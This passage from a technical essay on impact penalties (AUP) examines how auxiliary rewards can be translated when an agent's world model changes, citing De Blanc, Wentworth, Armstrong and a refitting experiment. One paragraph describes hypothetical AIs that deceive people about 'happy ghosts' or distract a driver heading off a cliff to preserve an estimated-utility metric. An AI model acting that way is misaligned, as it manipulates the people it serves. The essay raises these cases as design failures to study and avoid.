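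De Blanc proposes translating the goal through a map from the new model to the old one. He describes each model by tables that give the probability of each next state after each action, and of each observation in each state. A program searches for two maps, one from new states to old states and one back, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. A map can assign a state to several others with different probabilities, and the value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

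He tried this with an agent whose model contains a corridor of four locations. The agent can move left or right, can tell when it is at either end, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten searches, both ends mapped to the old ends, the second and fourth locations mapped to the old second and third, and the new middle location mapped to each of those two with probability of about one half. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

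The result is less satisfactory for a set of auxiliary goals. Suppose the agent can also stand still, and its auxiliary rewards are random numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ for the four old locations. The translated rewards are roughly

u₁, u₂, (u₂ + u₃)/2, u₃, u₄

Under every translated reward, the middle location is worth the average of its two neighbours, so it is never the only best place to stand. If its floor became so slippery that the agent could slide across but not stop there, none of these rewards would reflect the loss. The translation keeps goals about the old locations but adds none that depend on the new one.

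De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says the computation isn't practical for large models. It couldn't handle a table with a separate entry for each of billions of SafeLife states.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* contains a small example in which the old categories lead to harmful decisions. In its toy world, an agent must bring people water within two steps of being asked. It sorts situations and actions into 27 categories, which are enough as long as only one person asks at a time. If two people ask at once and the agent spends the first step on its own task, it has time to serve only one of them. The old categories record only the first request, so they don't distinguish this case from the harmless one with a single request, and no readout of them can be right about both. In a version with two people, the agent needs 31 categories, and the old values permit eight harmful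 combinations of situation and action.

#### What the variables refer to

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a related problem in a comment on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), published under the username TurnTrout. He pointed out that a utility function depends on variables in the agent's model, not directly on states of the world. These variables need not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and may care how happy the ghosts are.

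An AI could preserve these people's attainable utility in two ways. It could preserve how happy they can expect the ghosts to be, but then an action that convinces them many ghosts are happy counts as valuable, even if it only deceives them. Or it could preserve how happy the ghosts can actually be, which has no clear meaning if there are no ghosts.

Turner agreed and added an example. Suppose someone is about to drive off a cliff and would realize it if they kept thinking. The realization would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI that preserves this estimate has a reason to distract them. He accepted that the theory wasn't accurate enough to use as an explicit objective. He said AUP tries to avoid this problem by penalizing the AI for catastrophically disempowering behaviour, so that it doesn't obstruct people's ability to get what they want.

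This reply avoids having to define people's utility, but the AI's auxiliary rewards are also functions of variables in a model, and a latent feature may not correspond to anything people would recognize. Such an error probably matters less in an auxiliary reward than in the main goal, because the agent never tries to maximize the auxiliary goals while doing its task. Matthew Barnett argued in the same discussion that optimizing a slightly wrong utility function might be catastrophic, but that slightly wrong auxiliary goals would probably not cause a similar failure. However, a feature that no longer corresponds to the paint tank also won't protect the tank.

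Kaj Sotala suggested that people get through ontological crises by asking what the old concept was for. For example, American law once gave landowners everything above their land without limit, so the arrival of aeroplanes raised the question of whether flying over someone's land was trespassing. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, partly because every flight across the country would otherwise have exposed its operator to countless lawsuits. Turner liked the idea but was puzzled by how someone could check whether a new worldview serves their values while those values seem undefined. The difficulty is greater for random auxiliary rewards, since nobody intended a particular reward to mean anything.

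#### Later ideas about translation

Wentworth later called the general difficulty the *pointers problem*. If people's values depend on variables in their own models, an AI needs a way to find what those variables refer to in its model or in the world. For AUP, this explains why a list of weights is meaningless without its encoder, but it doesn't justify any particular way of moving the weights to a new one.

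Wentworth has also worked with David Lorell on *natural latents*, hidden variables that different models are likely to share. A natural latent explains how separate parts of an observation are related, and it can still be inferred if one part is missing. The temperature of a gas is a rough example, since it can be estimated from almost any part of the gas. Under suitable conditions, another model that makes the same predictions must contain enough information to calculate the same variable.

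If a latent feature met these conditions, designers could reasonably expect to reconstruct it from the new features. But nobody has shown that SafeLife's encoder learns such features, and the guarantee may not cover what AUP is meant to protect. For example, if we divide a SafeLife screen into a few large regions, only one may show whether a particular green pattern is intact. The guarantee also assumes that both models make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply directly when the new model corrects the old one's mistakes.

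*Model splintering* is Stuart Armstrong's term for what happens when the features that define a goal stop fitting the world as the agent's model changes. Old data often isn't enough to determine how to extend the goal. A reward learned from pictures without a water tank is equally consistent with valuing a full tank, valuing an empty one or being indifferent. Choosing among these requires more information, such as why the designers wanted the reward. In AUP, a translation that matches perfectly on old frames may therefore still handle the new categories incorrectly.

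### Four ways to respond

Suppose the robot's new encoder has three features, for the battery, the paint tank and a water tank, in that order. The old encoder doesn't respond to the water tank. The robot can keep all three full at once, and puncturing either tank removes 10 units from the total it can attain in that tank's feature. The old reward gave the paint tank a weight of 0.9 and the battery 0.1. The penalties, before multiplying by λ, depend on what the designers do:

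| Response | Puncture the paint tank | Puncture the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the old weights in their positions | 1 | 0 |
| Freeze the old encoder | 9 | 0 |
| Refit the old reward to the new features | 9 | 0 |
| Redraw the rewards (average over draws from 0 to 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Keep both sets (one old reward and one new, on average) | 7 | 2.5 |

#### Freeze the old encoder

The designers can keep using the old encoder, weights and Q-function for the penalty and use the new model for everything else. If the world has changed, they should also retrain the Q-function. The penalty still measures what it did before, on the same scale, so λ keeps its meaning. But the penalty still won't include the water tank, and its response to unfamiliar objects remains unpredictable.

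De Blanc considers a similar option, in which the designers define the agent's goal entirely in terms of its sensory inputs. A change of model then can't make the goal undefined. He finds the option unsatisfactory because sensory inputs are only a proxy for what happens in the world, and the agent may manipulate them. The option also depends on keeping the same inputs. If the designers replace the robot's camera, the old encoder may give meaningless outputs or not run at all.

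#### Refit the old reward

The designers can also run both encoders on the same frames, record the old auxiliary reward for each frame, and find the weights on the new features that best reproduce it. They then train a new Q-function. In the example, the fitted weights are 0.1 for the battery, 0.9 for the paint tank and 0 for the water tank.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study a similar translation problem in inferring people's preferences from their feedback. They treat an ontology as a list of feature strengths for each course of events and assume that the value of a course of events is a weighted sum of its feature strengths. They prove that one set of features can replace another if a linear map turns the substitute features into the originals and also fits the person's beliefs about what they observe.

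AUP needs only the first part of this condition. If φ_old = Aφ_new in every state, then

w·φ_old = (Aᵀw)·φ_new

and refitting reproduces every old reward exactly. It works even if the new encoder stretches the old features or adds others. If the relationship isn't linear, a more flexible function may still work. A result in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* gives the exact limit: an old measure carries over unchanged if, and only if, it never assigns different values to cases that the new code treats as identical.

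If the fit is only approximate, the penalty can be wrong by as much as the slack calculated earlier for features that only roughly fit the true goal. The choice of frames also matters. If the two tanks were equally full in every frame, weights of 0.45 on each would fit as well as 0.9 on the paint tank alone. Puncturing either tank would then give a penalty of 4.5, half the earlier penalty for the paint tank.

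*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, by Csaba Balogh, tested a form of refitting while a network was still learning. The network had to retain 48 judgements about which actions were permissible, while further training deliberately made its hidden features for a harmful and a harmless word more alike. After each proposed update, a program tried to fit a new readout that separated permissible from impermissible actions by a fixed margin without using very large weights. If it couldn't, it tried smaller updates, and if those failed too, it kept the old network. The network retained all 48 judgements in each of three runs. Without refitting, as many as 18 were wrong at some point.

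Keeping the readout fixed and adjusting the updates to suit it also preserved the judgements, but the program then rejected 108 to 112 of the 120 updates, compared with 72 in one run with refitting. Refitting therefore restricted the network's learning less. The experiment had exact labels for all 48 judgements. In AUP, the old rewards could serve as labels, but they would reflect only what the old encoder measured, not what people wanted it to protect.

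#### Redraw the rewards

The designers can redraw the rewards by discarding the old ones, drawing new weights for the new features and training new Q-functions. The penalty then counts effects on the water tank immediately. If the weights were drawn without favoring any direction, the average penalty would not depend on how retraining happened to order, reverse or rotate the features. But a single new draw may give the paint tank very little weight.

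The average can still change when the new model divides the world more finely. Suppose the robot can stay in either the paint booth or the storeroom, and each has a feature with a random weight between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, the robot's attainable reward per step is roughly the higher weight, which averages 2/3. Closing either place leaves an average of 1/2, a loss of 0.17. Then suppose a new model divides the storeroom into nine bays, each with its own feature. The highest of the ten weights averages 10/11. Closing the whole storeroom now causes a loss of 0.41, and closing the paint booth causes a loss of 0.009. The penalty for closing the storeroom is now about 45 times the penalty for closing the booth, although neither room has changed.

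Changing the representation also doesn't lead to a penalty for past damage. If the robot punctured the water tank last week, adding a feature for the tank today won't penalize the robot, because each step's comparison with doing nothing starts from the current state, where the tank is already punctured.

#### Keep both sets

The designers can keep the old encoder and its rewards and add new rewards based on the new features. The penalty then counts a change that either set registers. This is the safest response when nobody knows which of the old features mattered, but averaging weakens the protection. In the example, the penalty for puncturing the paint tank is 9 with the old reward alone and 7 when averaged over the combined set. If the new reward gave the paint tank no weight, the combined penalty would be 4.5.

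Taking the larger of the two sets' penalties avoids the dilution, but it lets errors in either set's Q-values raise the penalty. Each new reward also requires more training, and the robot must run every encoder it keeps. Designers could limit this extra computation by removing old rewards. They would store a list of test actions, such as puncturing each tank in a simulator, and remove an old reward only if the penalties for those actions hardly change without it.
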